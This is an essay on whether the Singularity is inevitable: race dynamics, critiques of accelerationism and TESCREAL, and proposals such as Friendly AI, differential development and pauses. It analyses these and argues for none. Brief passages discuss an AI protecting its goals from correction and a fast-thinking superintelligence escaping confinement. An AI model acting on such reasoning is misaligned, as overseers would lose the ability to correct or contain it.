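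A common objection is that nothing grows exponentially for ever, as with rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they have eaten the foliage. Kurzweil told ACM Ubiquity, a computing magazine, in 2006 that when one kind of information technology reaches its limits, exponential progress "just yields to another paradigm". He counted the integrated circuit as the fifth paradigm in computing. In the Q&A about his 2005 book, he compared the "AI Winter", when interest and money left the field, to the internet bust, which did not end the internet.

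Five paradigms mean four successful handovers. From that record, Laplace's rule gives an 83 per cent chance (5 in 6) that the next handover will succeed and about a 63 per cent chance that the next three all will. Such a record can make continued progress likely but not inevitable. Companies also had to decide to pay for each handover.

Vinge was more careful. He wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", meaning that nobody could prevent it if it was possible, but he had doubts about whether it was. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed. If they were right, Vinge wrote, the computers of the day might be ten billion times less powerful than a brain, and the Singularity might never come. People would instead get a golden age with very powerful hardware, and then an end to progress.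 His list of his nonfiction, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, includes a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

Effective accelerationists claim inevitability more strongly in some places than in others. The pseudonymous Beff Jezos announced the movement on Twitter in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés quotes its manifesto as saying that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped" and that "going back is not an ...". In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) make a weaker claim. They argue from physics that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter gets better at capturing energy, and that intelligence helps it do so. They also want to speed up progress and complain that heavy regulation slows it, so it is not obvious that nobody could stop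 it.

A reader who commented on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's treatable cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the soil. The joke illustrates a gap in the argument, which is that even if physics favours an outcome, people need some further reason to help it along.

Some heads of AI companies have called the change unstoppable, including Altman in his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything", which Fisher and Severini cite. They find a less settled view in *The Coming Wave* (2023) by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to run Microsoft's AI division. Suleyman sometimes writes as if exponential growth were simply a property of technology. Elsewhere he explains it by demand, falling costs and the incentives of inventors and executives. Those are good reasons to expect progress, but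 governments and customers can change them, so they do not make it inevitable.

### The race

Vinge based his case for inevitability on competition rather than a law of progress. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country or company that bans one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He thought this competition would continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it.

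Suppose two countries, A and B, can each build a superintelligent machine or hold back. The numbers in the table are invented and show how good each result is for A.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3 | 0 |
| A builds | 4 | 1 |

A does better by building whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B builds. B reasons the same way, so both build and get 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have got if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each country builds because the other might, so neither has to want a Singularity.

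The more groups that could build the machine, the less likely it is that all of them will hold back. If each of twenty groups independently has a 95 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is 36 per cent. With three groups it is 86 per cent. The argument for inevitability is therefore stronger when the technology is cheap enough for many groups to build.

Vinge used the same reasoning against safety rules, arguing that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favour the dangerous models. Fisher and Severini consider competition so central to belief in the Singularity that they want to add a "competition explosion" to the intelligence explosion and speed explosion that Chalmers describes.

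The weak point is the 4 in the table, which assumes that the winner of the race benefits from winning. Vinge himself gave a reason to doubt this when he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. If building alone is worth only 2, because A may lose control of its own machine, A does better by holding back if B also holds back. If B builds with probability p, holding back is worth 3(1 − p) to A and building is worth 2(1 − p) + p, so A should hold back whenever p is less than one half.

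In this version, each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If both are convinced the machine is inevitable, both will build it, and they will seem to have been right. Fisher and Severini reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

Vinge's argument is still the best one for inevitability, because it explains why even frightened people might go on building. It shows that stopping would be difficult. How difficult depends on the dangers of winning, the number of competitors and whether they can check on each other, all of which can change.

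### Laws of acceleration since 1904

Fisher and Severini mainly criticize the belief that history follows a curve that people can extend into the future. They show that this belief is older than computers. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology from the rate at which coal production doubled. He later applied it to human thought, and in 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, which did not happen.

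The S-curve, which sceptics favour, has failed too. Theodore Modis, who supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's 2005 book and became one of his most persistent critics, thinks that growth under competition follows S-curves. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent. When Fisher and Severini wrote, about 92 per cent of Americans were online and the share was still rising. Modis had warned that his figure was only notional, but internet use is about the easiest case for an S-curve, because a percentage of the population cannot exceed 100. The whole history of technology is a harder case because it has no known ceiling and depends on wars, discoveries and decisions that curves leave out.

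Two missed predictions count against anyone who claims to have found a law, because a law should not have exceptions. But scholars with a point to make picked these two, so they are not a fair sample of long-range forecasts.

More cautious writers may depend on the same curves without noticing. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* rejects Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments about dates and relies on surveys of experts instead. Fisher and Severini point out that only 31 per cent of those invited to the more recent survey replied, and about 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. Experts who attend such conferences probably already think AGI is worth worrying about. If they got their expectations from singularitarians, the surveys reported the old forecast as expert opinion.

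Fisher and Severini also cite economists who found that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years, so the same progress takes twice the effort after each halving. This is evidence against acceleration as a natural tendency, but weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which machines would supply the extra effort. None of this history is relevant to Vinge's race, which depends on what competitors want and fear.

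### Who gains

Other critics focus more on what the forecast does for the people who make it than on whether it is right. In *Whose Singularity?*, Davis (2021) argues that optimists who expect machines to liberate humanity and pessimists who expect them to enslave it are both usually technological determinists. They treat general AI as something that evolves by itself, although people build it for their own purposes. Davis asks what those purposes are and who will get to live for ever, a question he says Kurzweil, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin and the investor Peter Thiel do not address.

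His answer is "corporate sovereignty". A corporation already outlives its members. If its executives could merge with a worldwide AI network, he argues, they could keep their wealth and power permanently, beyond any government's reach. He mentions Calico, which Google's investment arm helped create in 2013 to "solve" death, and the interest of Thiel and Google's other founder, Larry Page, in floating settlements and private city-states.

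These projects show that some very rich people would like to escape both death and the state, but not that this wish drives the development of AI. A simpler explanation is that customers pay for AI. In 2021, Davis also called the Singularity "a possibility, not a probability", partly because AI at the time didn't understand language. Language models have since made that reason much weaker, but his objection to determinism doesn't depend on it.

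O'Sullivan writes in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that when technology leaders say nobody can stop progress, "what they mean is, you can't stop us". He describes how a forecast might fulfil itself, a process he calls "the manufacture of inevitability". Companies announce that AGI is near. Investors fund them, researchers follow the money and prestige, and governments delay regulation to avoid handicapping their national champions. Other kinds of AI lose funding, and the future comes to resemble the prediction because the prediction attracted the resources.

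In his account, talk of a race is especially useful to the companies. Each can say that if it slows down, a less careful rival will win. By that argument, "Speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness", and anyone who proposes a pause seems irresponsible. The public also hears less about people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose every movement is directed by software.

O'Sullivan cites OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023 as evidence that profit comes first. The board acted over concerns about his candour, but employees threatened to leave and Microsoft, which had invested billions in the company, offered to hire them. Altman returned, and board members resigned. The episode shows how little power the board had against investors and staff. It is weaker evidence of what any of them believed, since an employee could have supported Altman as the best person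 to make AGI safe.

The developers' warnings do have political influence. In May 2023 a short public statement, signed by many AI researchers and executives, compared the risk of extinction from AI to that from nuclear war. Fisher and Severini note that less than two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited such warnings when he proposed steps towards global governance of AI. This supports O'Sullivan's claim that prophecy brings influence, but in this case the warnings pushed a leader towards regulation rather than away from it.

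Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, worried about the effect on everyone else. In his *New York Times* op-ed "The First Church of Robotics", he argued that the Singularity appeals to computer scientists because they are as frightened of death as anyone. The Frailest Thing's *Jaron Lanier on the Religion of Singularity* (2010) discussed the op-ed on the day it appeared. A longer extract in Center for Genetics and Society's *The futures that don't need us, that didn't happen* includes his main complaint, that the technologists' religion tells people "to wait politely as their very souls are made obsolete", when "civility, human improvement, these are still choices". He wanted engineers to present technology as a service that gives people more options. Sandberg had predicted in 1996 that the idea would make people passive because the responsibility would scare them. In Lanier's account, believers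 are passive for a different reason, since they have no responsibility to fear. His objection would apply even if superintelligence were certain to arrive, because people would still have to decide how to treat each other in the meantime.

### The comparison with Marxism

Sandberg had also compared the Singularity's supposed inevitability to that of the dictatorship of the proletariat. The futurist Nikola Danaylov, who runs the Singularity Weblog, has developed the comparison. He grew up in communist Bulgaria, where school textbooks presented the future as inevitable. In *NOT Logic, BIOLogic*, Danaylov (2026) writes that Marx thought people could slow the revolution but not stop it. He says many in Silicon Valley now believe the same about technology, with exponential growth in place of class struggle.

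Danaylov is interested in how certainty affects the people who hold it. He doesn't conclude that they must be wrong because Marx was. To someone who believes the future is fixed, anyone who resists it is "an obstacle to be removed" rather than an opponent to persuade. Certainty also excuses the builders, since nobody can blame them for something they could not have stopped.

There is some sign of this among accelerationists. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* reports that they present the choice as "accelerate or die" and dismiss doubters as "decels" or "doomers". Name-calling is much milder than what communist governments did to their opponents, and those governments had police and prisons as well as a theory of history. Still, the comparison explains why effective accelerationists campaign to speed up something they consider inevitable.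 Such a campaign makes sense only if people can change when it happens, and the movement needs opponents to explain any delay.

Danaylov also discloses his own stake in the question. He came to believe in the Singularity in 2006, when he read Kurzweil, and built a podcast on the idea. He now makes his living as a sceptic and advises readers to discount his opinion accordingly.

### The TESCREAL thesis

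The broadest political criticism comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. In "The TESCREAL Bundle", a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they traced the goal of building AGI to seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (the hope of spreading through the universe and transforming it), rationalism (the movement that grew up around LessWrong), effective altruism and longtermism. They argued that these ideologies descend from twentieth-century eugenics, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children, and that they still carry some of its prejudices. They also argued that engineers can't test a machine meant to do everything, and should build testable systems for defined tasks instead.

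In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) also groups transhumanism and longtermism together, adds total utilitarianism (the view that the best future contains the largest sum of well-being), and calls the combination the "techno-utopian complex". One of his examples is Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, which includes any permanent failure of humanity to reach technological maturity. Under this definition, a fair and sustainable society that never made another major technological advance would belong in the same category as a nuclear holocaust. This makes giving up superintelligence for good look like a catastrophe, but it doesn't make superintelligence inevitable, and it leaves room for a long delay.

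Members of the movements have replied. In "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" (2023), Eli Sennesh and the sociologist James Hughes called an early version of the thesis a conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles. In "The 'TESCREAL' Bungle" (2024), published in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism, Ozy Brennan objected that Gebru and Torres treat the seven movements as one and take philosophers' thought experiments out of context.

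Both sides have a point. The movements share people and ideas. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Sandberg and Hanson all took part in the Extropians' debates of the 1990s, and Yudkowsky later founded LessWrong. But a shared history is poor evidence of a shared view about AGI. Jezos and bayeslord, for example, attack what they call the "anti-AGI factions" of effective altruism. Similarly, the link to eugenics may reveal prejudice in how some people picture a better humanity, but it cannot show whether anyone will build a superintelligence or whether anyone could prevent it.

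### Believers who want to stop it

The political critics often say that people who fear superintelligence also think it is inevitable. In *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed, the technology writer Molly White describes AI safety advocates as people who believe that AGI is inevitable and want to develop it slowly enough for it to be beneficial. This fits those who join a laboratory because they think somebody will build AGI anyway. It doesn't fit the many people who signed an open letter in March 2023 asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They would have had little reason to sign if they thought nothing could change the outcome. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also treats building superintelligence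 as a possibility rather than a certainty.

It is also easy to suggest self-interested motives for either side. O'Sullivan thinks executives who warn of extinction gain by avoiding regulation. Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, suspects that some of the same executives want more regulation, because it would protect their companies from new competitors. Either explanation may be true of particular people, but a belief that serves someone's interests can still be correct.

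It matters who says that AGI is inevitable. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse has no influence over the Moon, but the head of a leading AI company who says that nobody can stop AGI is one of the few people whose decisions could slow it down. The statement is partly a prediction about rivals and partly an announcement of what the company intends to do, which the company can change. Outsiders can check the part about rivals by looking at how many there are, what they can afford and what they would do if the company stopped.

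## How could present choices change its direction?

People who think they can steer the Singularity disagree about which decisions matter. Futurists have mostly described several possible futures and asked readers to choose one. Engineers and economists have proposed more specific changes to machines' goals, the order in which technologies arrive, or the taxes companies pay.

### Treder's seven futures

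Treder offered his seven futures, from Extinction to Nirvana, as options to choose among. He thought nobody could predict which one would happen, and he expected the real outcome to be a blend of them.

Some of his futures follow from a particular decision. In Enslavement, engineers build intelligent machines without an artificial conscience, and the machines breed people like dogs. In Stagnation, opponents of science, from creationists to radical environmentalists, halt research, and famine and nuclear war return the world to something like the nineteenth century. In the much happier Uplift, an elected council from all nations makes sure every part of the world gets a fair share of brain implants and other enhancements. By 2100, more than half the people on Earth have chosen to have them.

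People have little control over some of the other futures. Treder lists an asteroid, for example, as one cause of Extinction. The options also favour fast progress, since halting research brings a second Dark Age and even slow progress leads to billions of deaths. None of the options has people giving up one dangerous technology and carrying on with the rest, which is what most advocates of a pause want. Treder also quotes Kurzweil's opinion that halting progress is "essentially impossible", which would rule out Stagnation if he is right.

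### Cascio's four paths

Jamais Cascio's talk at the 2007 Singularity Summit, "Openness and the Metaverse Singularity", started from technologies that people were already using. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) published the text. He and two colleagues had sketched four directions for the "metaverse", a general name for virtual worlds and for digital information laid over the real one. They sorted technologies by whether they simulate a world or add to the existing one, and by whether they focus on the user or the user's surroundings. Cascio later noticed that each direction could also lead to a Singularity.

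| Path | What people use | Where machine intelligence comes in | What a bad choice could build in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual worlds (simulation, focused on the user) | online worlds where they may spend most of their work and leisure time | computer-controlled characters become indistinguishable from people | bodies that reflect only the designers' fantasies |
| Mirror worlds (simulation, focused on surroundings) | detailed models of the real world, fed by sensors, as an advanced Google Earth might be | machine analysts make sense of the flood of data | a wider gap between people who have the information and people who don't |
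| Augmented reality (addition, focused on surroundings) | information laid over whatever they are looking at | software agents learn what to show and what to leave out | filters that promote sponsors and hide their competitors |
| Lifelogging (addition, focused on the user) | devices that record what they see, say and do | a digital companion learns to imitate its owner's thinking so that it can index the memories | constant surveillance |

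Cascio said that none of these systems would need to be self-aware or able to modify itself, but that each could eventually lead to such a machine. He focused on who designs the systems and whose interests they serve. He argued that software reflects its makers' biases, even when a program evolves by trial and error, because people set the goal and decide which versions survive. The first intelligent machines would therefore start with their makers' preferences. He worried less that they would be biased, which people would expect, than that nobody would be able to see what the bias was.

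He proposed an "Open Singularity". He wanted the discussion to at least include more than the few hundred people in the room, and would have preferred to publish the software as well, so that millions of people could look for flaws. He admitted that there would be accidents and that some people would do harm, but he thought secrecy carried the same risks and left fewer people able to respond. He cited computer security and the international response to SARS as evidence.

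Openness works well when repairing a flaw is faster than exploiting it. Programmers can fix a hole in a web browser within days, but doctors can't protect everyone from a new virus that quickly. If one user in a million wants to cause a catastrophe, releasing a dangerous program to 100 million users gives it to a hundred such people, and nobody can recall the copies. But Cascio's case for wider participation still holds, because the public can help decide how a company uses a system without everyone owning a copy.

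Developers trained the leading AI systems of the 2020s largely on text, an approach that doesn't really fit any of his four paths. His point about makers' preferences still applies to these systems, because companies decide which answers to reward during training.

### Wood's Singularity Principles

Cascio admitted that he didn't know how to make the Singularity democratic. David Wood, who chairs the discussion group London Futurists, has tried to write down the rules. Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles*, a summary of his 2022 book, lists 21 of them. Six concern the goals of a project, six the features of a good product, five the conduct of developers and four enforcement. For example, Wood asks developers to consider rare but extreme outcomes and to reject systems that nobody can explain.

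The rules about goals come first because it is easier to ask whether a project is desirable before people have other reasons to defend it. In Transpolitica's *Analysing goals and potential outcomes*, Wood compares a prestigious project to Frankenstein's monster. Once it is under way, people continue because they feel committed to it, are loyal to colleagues or believe they are in a race that only one competitor can win.

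Transpolitica's *Responsible development* would let AI systems recommend the next step in developing a product, but leave the final decision in any serious matter to people. Wood suggests having several independent AI systems check each recommendation. He also wants people to practise deciding without AI so they don't lose the ability. He expects governments to pay for much of the work on shared safety standards, since companies hurrying to release products are unlikely to do it on their own.

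Wood's most drastic rule is to halt development when developers can't follow his other rules and somebody blocks attempts to fix this. The model is Toyota, where any production-line worker who noticed a serious problem could pull a cord to stop the line. Transpolitica's *Evolution and enforcement* explains that production slowed at first but quality improved, which helped the company in the long run. The comparison is weaker for AI because Toyota owned the whole line and gained from the better cars, while an AI company that stops may only lose customers to a rival. Wood recognises this and wants democratic governments to turn the rules into law, much as the United States began using the law to break up monopolies in the 1890s.

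### Setting the goals before the capability arrives

Yudkowsky's Friendly AI is a proposal for designers to set an AI's goals before it becomes powerful, so that those goals are good for people.

The order matters because a capable machine has a reason to protect whatever goals it already has. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Gandhi. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse because he doesn't want people to die. A benevolent AI would likewise try to stay benevolent as it redesigned itself, but an AI with bad goals would try to keep those, so its makers might not get a chance to correct them.

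It is difficult to decide what goals a machine should have. In 2004 Yudkowsky suggested that the machine should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Chalmers saw risks in two obvious approaches. A machine designed to satisfy human desires might change those desires to make them easier to satisfy, and one given the same desires as people might compete with them for the same things. Leaving human welfare out of the goals could be just as bad, since a machine that values scientific progress and is indifferent to people has no reason to keep them alive.

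It is also unclear how to put the goals into the machine. Programmers could write them directly into some designs, but a system that learns, such as a language model, acquires its goals during training. Its developers control only the starting point, the training method and the rewards.

The goals then have to survive every redesign. In the earlier example, a hundredfold increase in intelligence took 49 generations. If each generation has a 99 per cent chance of passing on its goals intact, the chance that they survive all 49 steps is 61 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per step, it is 95 per cent. Chalmers imagines a crisis in which an AI can save the world only by building a powerful successor at once, with no time to get the successor's values right.

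Another option is to start with copied or enhanced human brains, which would probably have human values, though Chalmers expected them to keep human faults too. In 1993 Vinge had hoped that enhancing people would be the safer route, but he ended up unsure. He feared that it would create "a rather sinister elite". He also worried that humans have evolved to see competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

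Yudkowsky now thinks nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the right goals, and he wants governments to stop companies from building one.

### Changing the order of arrival

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones to change the order in which they arrive. The idea comes from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002). It doesn't require preventing any technology forever, so it could work even if people eventually build every possible technology.

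The followers of the Chinese philosopher Mo Zi may be a precedent from more than two thousand years ago. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes how, during a period of constant war between states, they tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours, spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under siege, hoping to make aggression impractical. Any success they had was temporary, because the state of Qin had conquered all its rivals by 221 BC.

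Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in year 5 and the defence against it in year 8, leaving people exposed for three years. The table uses an illustrative 10 per cent chance of disaster in each year of exposure.

| Decision | Hazard arrives | Defence arrives | Exposed years | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | year 5 | year 8 | 3 | 27% |
| Delay the hazard by two years | year 7 | year 8 | 1 | 10% |
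| Advance the defence by two years | year 5 | year 6 | 1 | 10% |
| Do both | year 7 | year 6 | 0 | 0% |

Delaying the hazard and advancing the defence reduce the exposure equally, but a delay needs the cooperation of everyone who could build the dangerous technology, while a single laboratory may be able to finish the defence early. The delay also postpones any benefits of the technology, but it gives people two more years to prepare in ways the table leaves out, such as training inspectors or negotiating a treaty.

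Delaying a hazard helps less when researchers need the hazard itself to develop the defence. If the defence always takes three years of work after the hazard appears, moving the hazard to year 7 moves the defence to year 10, and people are still exposed for three years. This may be true of some AI safety research, because researchers can't test a method on a kind of system that nobody has built.

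A technology can also be both a hazard and a defence. The biology behind a vaccine may help someone make a weapon, and a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, which attracts investment and speeds up development.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a version that relies more on acceleration. He called it defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in his 2023 essay "My Techno-Optimism", which was partly a response to effective accelerationism. He favoured technologies that make defending easier than attacking, such as cleaner indoor air to limit epidemics, more secure software and better ways of checking claims online. He preferred defences that don't depend on a central authority, because people who feel unsafe may accept a powerful ruler in exchange for protection.

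Air filters and secure software are worth having whether or not a Singularity comes, and no rival has to agree to them first. But it is far from clear what would count as a defence against a hostile superintelligence. In a January 2025 follow-up, Buterin considered preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. This much stronger measure is a plan for delay, and it would need wide agreement.

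### Redirecting innovation towards workers

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology raises most people's wages only if it makes workers more productive or gives them new tasks, and if workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. They want researchers to design AI tools that help people do more, which they call "machine usefulness", instead of machines that imitate people.

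Acemoglu and Johnson propose changing how labour and machines are taxed. They estimate that the United States taxes labour at more than 25 per cent and equipment and software at less than 5 per cent. Suppose a worker costs 100 before tax to do a job and a machine costs 110. In a simplified calculation with tax rates of 25 and 5 per cent, the worker costs 125 after tax and the machine 115.50, so the company buys the machine even though it is less efficient. With a 15 per cent tax on both, the worker costs 115 and the machine 126.50, so the worker keeps the job. Acemoglu and Johnson also want governments to fund research into tools that complement workers. They point to renewable energy as a field where public policy has already redirected innovation.

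It can be hard to tell which tools to favour, because the same language model can help an accountant serve more clients or let her employer dismiss her. The proposal also depends on people having something to contribute. If a machine could do every part of the job better for a tenth of the price, a modest change in tax would make no difference.

Wood considers that case in *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), on his blog dw2. If AGI does nearly all jobs better than people, most people lose their economic power and depend on whoever owns the machines. He thinks this could go badly even if the owners aren't wicked, because fear of one another could lead them to put their own security first. He argues that the public should act before that point, while it still has some influence over the owners.

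### Where decisions enter the models

Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion allows that choices could prevent one. People or machines might not want to build the next system, or someone might actively prevent it. He called these cases motivational defeaters and thought they were more likely than a disaster or a shortage of resources to stop an explosion.

A decision not to build more capable AI could come before human-level AI, between human-level AI and AI+, or between AI+ and AI++. Humans would probably make the decision in the first two stages. In the last, the machines might make it, although people could have designed them not to want successors. A believer in the singularity could reply that a single AI+ with a strong desire to build a better system is enough. Chalmers agreed that this might be true if that system came first. If it came later, existing AI+ systems might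 be able to restrain it. The goals of the first AI+ could therefore matter far more than those of later ones.

People's choices also affect both terms in Bostrom's equation, in which the growth of intelligence equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Investors and governments affect optimisation power through the money, researchers and chips they supply. A company that publishes a new method lowers recalcitrance for its competitors, and a law that requires months of testing before each upgrade has much the same effect as raising it. The equation doesn't show how large these effects would be. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* quotes Bostrom's warning that his equations are "intended for illustration only".

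The equation is only an illustration, but it suggests that human effort has less influence as machines do more of the research. Halving human effort slows progress by almost half when people do 95 per cent of the research, but by only 2.5 per cent when machines do 95 per cent. People could still cut off the machines' supply of chips or electricity, provided they had kept control of it. A parliament could pass a law during a takeoff that lasted several years, but in one that lasted days people would have to rely on whatever they had already prepared.

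The equation describes the speed of an explosion and has no term for the machines' goals. Slowing the explosion therefore improves its direction only if people use the extra time to improve it.

### Steering without foresight

If nobody can see beyond the Singularity, it is hard to know which choices would make it better. Wood includes unpredictability in his definition in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*. He quotes the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote in 1873 about "singular points" where a tiny influence has enormous results, as when frost loosens a rock balanced on a mountainside. Wood concludes that people must act before they reach such a point. But Maxwell's example can also support the opposite conclusion, because if an immeasurably small push decides which valley the rock falls into, the person who pushes it can't know which one they are choosing.

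One reply is that starting conditions persist. The framers of the American constitution could not foresee aeroplanes or the internet, yet every state still has two senators because of a compromise they made in 1787. Cascio and Yudkowsky both rely on a similar idea when they hope that the first machines' values will influence all later machines. This is the only reply in which present choices could still help after people had lost control. However, a mistake could persist as easily as a good decision, so people would have to get the values right in advance.

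Other people prefer steps they can reverse. Suppose a new system is equally likely to bring a gain of 10 or a loss of 10, and nobody can withdraw it after release. Releasing it now is worth nothing on average. If a year of testing brings a loss of 1 but reveals which result to expect, waiting is worth 4 on average, because half the time the developers release the system and gain 10, and otherwise they cancel the release. Wood's laws, which legislators should be able to revise quickly, follow this approach. So do his "canary signals", early signs that an AI system is about to change dramatically, although experts disagree about which signs to trust.

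The approach fails if the dangerous change comes without warning. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge was hopeful about a slow takeoff, but he compared the start of a very fast one to an avalanche or earthquake and said it might be beyond any rational planning. Building a superintelligence might also be irreversible.

People may also be able to rule out particular outcomes without predicting the rest. Wood imagines a nuclear bomb that will go off when a radioactive atom decays. Nobody can predict when that will happen, but everyone knows the result will be terrible, and removing the bomb helps no matter when it would have exploded. This reply requires the least foresight. A government can ban AI systems from launching nuclear weapons without knowing what else those systems will do.

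Such a limit is difficult to enforce on something more intelligent than its guards. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. A minute for the captors would give the prisoner almost two years to plan an escape. The engineer Eric Drexler thought people could confine such machines and use them safely, but Vinge considered confinement impractical. A ban on building the machine avoids this problem, but it has to cover everyone who could build one.

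### When others don't cooperate

Competition might undo all of these choices. Chalmers once discussed the Singularity with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, and asked whether the United States might try to prevent AI because of the risks. They agreed that it wouldn't, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first. Vinge had given much the same reason. Wood also accepts that one group's good decisions can have no effect if a reckless group overtakes it.

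Competition cancels the effects of some choices more than others. If a company one year ahead of its nearest rival stops for good, it may delay the technology by only a year. But if it finds a cheaper way to make AI reliable, rivals may copy it within months, because they want reliable products too. Friendly AI falls between these cases. Competitors have a reason to adopt good goals that put them at no disadvantage, but Vinge's argument against safety rules applies to any goals that make a system less capable.

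Wood has moved towards a pause, the option that competition threatens most. In August 2025 he wrote on dw2 that his priority had shifted from working out how to govern AGI as it arrives to pausing the development of any AI that could lead to a self-improving one. The pause would last until people had good grounds for confidence that AGI would be beneficial. He put the chance of a global pause at about two in three. Commenters told him it was 1 per cent, or impossible. None of these figures comes from a calculation, and Wood called his own a ballpark estimate.

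He argues for the higher figure on the grounds that governments have changed course before when they recognised a common danger. In the 1980s scientists warned that smoke from a nuclear war could block sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter", and he believes the warning helped change attitudes in Washington and Moscow. He wants to make the dangers of superintelligence equally clear and to show that people could get most of its benefits more safely. A few governments would start with simple agreements, backed by independent inspectors and a way to shut systems down remotely.

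A pause also needs a definition of what to pause. Transpolitica's *To AGI or not AGI?* considers allowing limited AI while forbidding anything that could lead to AGI, but experts disagree about which research could lead to it. One of Wood's readers expected companies to keep improving AI until it became AGI, with no obvious point at which the change happened.

Wood proposes controlling advanced chips. Only a few companies make them, and smaller groups are unlikely to assemble enough to reach a new level of capability first. Chip controls would make a pause easier to enforce as long as the most powerful systems need vast numbers of chips, but more efficient software could let smaller groups catch up.

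## What have deliberate choices changed so far?

In 2025 the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that human-level AI is not inevitable. He was responding to Sam Altman's 2019 remark, "Technology happens because it is possible", which deliberately echoed Robert Oppenheimer. Lovely thinks technology comes from human choices. He wrote that powerful forces influence those choices, but that people can shape these forces and have done so before. If he is right, there should be past examples of useful technologies that people could have built but didn't, and some sign of such choices in AI development since 2025.

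Lovely describes in *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder* how he first looked for moderate proposals, such as a "pause button", that would not get him dismissed as naive, but concluded that only stopping would avoid the dangers of machines that can fully replace human labour. He admits that the enormous sums going into AI are the best reason to think both that the companies will succeed and that nobody can stop them.

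Garrison Lovely wants more AI tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But he said on the *Complex Systems* podcast episode "Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely" that companies should not build AGI until they have won the public's agreement and demonstrated that it is safe. The host, Patrick McKenzie, replied that knowledge of proteins can also help someone make a biological weapon, so even the kind of AI Lovely likes would need rules.

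An essay from the Hoover Institution presents Lovely and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as two opposing kinds of "prophets" who offer a false choice between machines and humans. But its conclusion, "We are still driving the story", matches Lovely's view that people can shape the outcome.

### The Nuclear Freeze

Lovely says the history of the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign did a lot to convince him. In the early 1980s, the campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side able to verify that the other had stopped. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and that autumn voters in several states passed resolutions for a freeze.

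In December 1982 Congress turned down President Reagan's request for money to start making the MX, a new long-range missile. According to *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983), no modern president had lost a vote on an important weapons programme before. But Congress held up the money only until the next year, and fifty of the missiles eventually went into service.

Reagan never agreed to a freeze, and he won re-election easily in 1984. But in 1987 he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty abolishing their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each country sent inspectors to watch the other destroy its missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

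This was a real change of direction, because two governments gave up weapons they had already built and did without them for about thirty years. How much credit the movement deserves is less clear. According to White House documents, Reagan's staff took the movement very seriously, but it had lost momentum by 1984, and the treaty also depended on Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985.

### Human cloning

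In 1996 researchers in Edinburgh cloned a sheep, Dolly. President Clinton soon barred federal money for research on cloning humans, and other governments took similar steps. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, there is still no verified case of a cloned human, though many people expected the restrictions to achieve nothing. Karpf's *The myth of technological inevitability* reviews old issues of *Wired*, which repeatedly called human cloning inevitable between 1997 and 2002. The physicist Richard Seed wrote there in 1998, "If I don't do it, someone else will." The February 2001 cover said that somebody would clone a human within twelve months.

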